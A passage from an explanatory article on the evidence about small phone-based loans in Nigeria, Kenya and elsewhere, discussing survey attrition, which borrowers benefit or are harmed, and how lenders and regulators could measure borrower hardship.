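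The loans were also small. Kutchova's typical limit was $1.40, and the first loan in Nigeria averaged about $15. Among M-Shwari borrowers, interest over a year came to only 1.2% of household spending. Debts this small are unlikely to ruin many people, but the Nigerian lender offered up to $528 to customers who kept repaying, and the trial ended before most could have reached that limit. Debt traps also take time to develop. Three months into the Nigerian trial, borrowers still owed 46% of the credit they had received, so the survey reached many of them when they had benefited from the money but had not yet repaid it. M-Shwari's longer follow-up is more reassuring.

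Missing participants are a more serious problem in the Nigerian trial. The final sample was only 3.4% of applicants, mostly because few replied to the text message inviting them to take the survey. It included 2.8% of the automatically approved group and 4.1% of the other group. These rates differ partly because the researchers dropped people who had never received a credit score, which removed 31% of the automatically approved respondents but 13% of the others. The researchers weighted the data to correct for different response rates and found the groups similar in age, education and other characteristics. However, weighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure. If people in serious trouble with a loan were less willing to answer, the survey would overstate the benefit.

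The borrowers and lenders studied may also be unusually favourable cases. Park and colleagues note that customers in these studies had far more education than the national average, and almost everyone in the Nigerian sample used a bank account. According to VoxEU, researchers have mostly worked with relatively reputable lenders. Lenders whose apps shame borrowers in front of their relatives are unlikely to volunteer for such studies.

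### Who gains and who loses

Nielsen and colleagues use 405 studies of credit for people on low incomes to try to identify which borrowers benefit and which are harmed. They conclude that loans help most when borrowers already run a business, have a reasonably steady income and control the money themselves. Harm is more common among very poor households that borrow repeatedly for everyday needs, first-time entrepreneurs who take large loans, and people who face repeated shocks but must repay on a rigid schedule. Women benefit less when a male relative takes the money and leaves them with the debt.

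A trial in Egypt offered microcredit customers loans four times as large as their previous ones. Average profits barely changed because losses for the weakest entrepreneurs offset substantial gains for the most capable. A psychological questionnaire was a more reliable predictor of who would benefit than the size and record of their businesses, which lenders normally use. Lenders may therefore be wrong to assume that a good repayment record means a borrower will benefit from a larger loan.

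Most of this evidence doesn't come from small, automatic phone loans. About 40% of the studies explicitly concern microcredit, and many others study it under another name. The Egyptian trial and the pooled evidence that gains go mostly to existing businesses both come from microcredit. In Uganda, paying women's loans into digital accounts they controlled raised business profits by 15% compared with paying cash, but that study tested how the money was delivered, not phone-based scoring. The claim that lending too little can be as harmful as lending too much is based on records from five financial institutions, without random assignment. Nielsen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to every kind of credit.

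The review is more cautious about digital loans, warning of repeated refinancing, poorly understood fees and automated decisions that are hard to challenge. It also cites a Chinese state bank whose algorithm approved more applicants while reducing defaults. This shows that automated scoring can widen access without increasing the lender's risk, but not that the new borrowers were better off.

The digital trials provide only hints about which borrowers gain. In Nigeria, approval appeared to help unemployed applicants 0.167 standard deviations more than others, but the standard error was 0.222, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the Kenyan phone data, gains in income and work were larger for people without a credit bureau score, and there was some evidence that business loans led to larger gains. The result for people without a score is encouraging because footprint lenders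 hope to serve them, but it has the same problem with missing defaulters as the main study.

### What lenders and regulators could measure

Nielsen and colleagues recommend that lenders track more than repayment. Three of their measures need only modest additions to ordinary records:

- **Debt-service ratio:** the payments a borrower owes on all debts in a month, divided by income. A seller who earns 12,000 shillings and owes 1,975 has a ratio of 16%.
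- **Rollover rate:** the share of loans that borrowers renew, or repay by taking out another loan.
- **Loan-size progression:** how quickly a borrower's loans grow, ideally compared with income.

These measures can show that borrowers are in difficulty, but not whether the loans caused it. A lender that already approves a few applicants at random to test its model could use the same people to find out. It would survey them and a random sample of the refused applicants after three months, one year and two years, and ask about skipped meals, belongings sold, debts to other lenders and symptoms of depression. It would also have to track down defaulters and people who had changed their phone numbers, since leaving them out could reverse the result. Reporting the share in serious hardship, as well as the average, would make harm to a minority easier to see.

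Such a study has to be large. Suppose 20% of applicants would be in serious hardship without a loan and 25% with one. If everyone approved takes a loan and everyone refused goes without, a researcher needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If approval raises borrowing by only 37 percentage points, as in Nigeria, the difference between the groups shrinks to less than two points, and the researcher needs about 7,600 people in each. The Nigerian survey was far too small to detect harm of that size.

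A regulator could partly solve this problem with credit bureau records. If lenders told the bureau which applicants they had approved or refused at random, the bureau could compare the two groups' total debts and defaults across all lenders a year later. Defaulters and people who had deleted the app would stay in the data. The records wouldn't show whether anyone had gone without food, so the regulator would still need to survey a smaller sample. India requires lenders to report every loan, which would make this comparison easier there.
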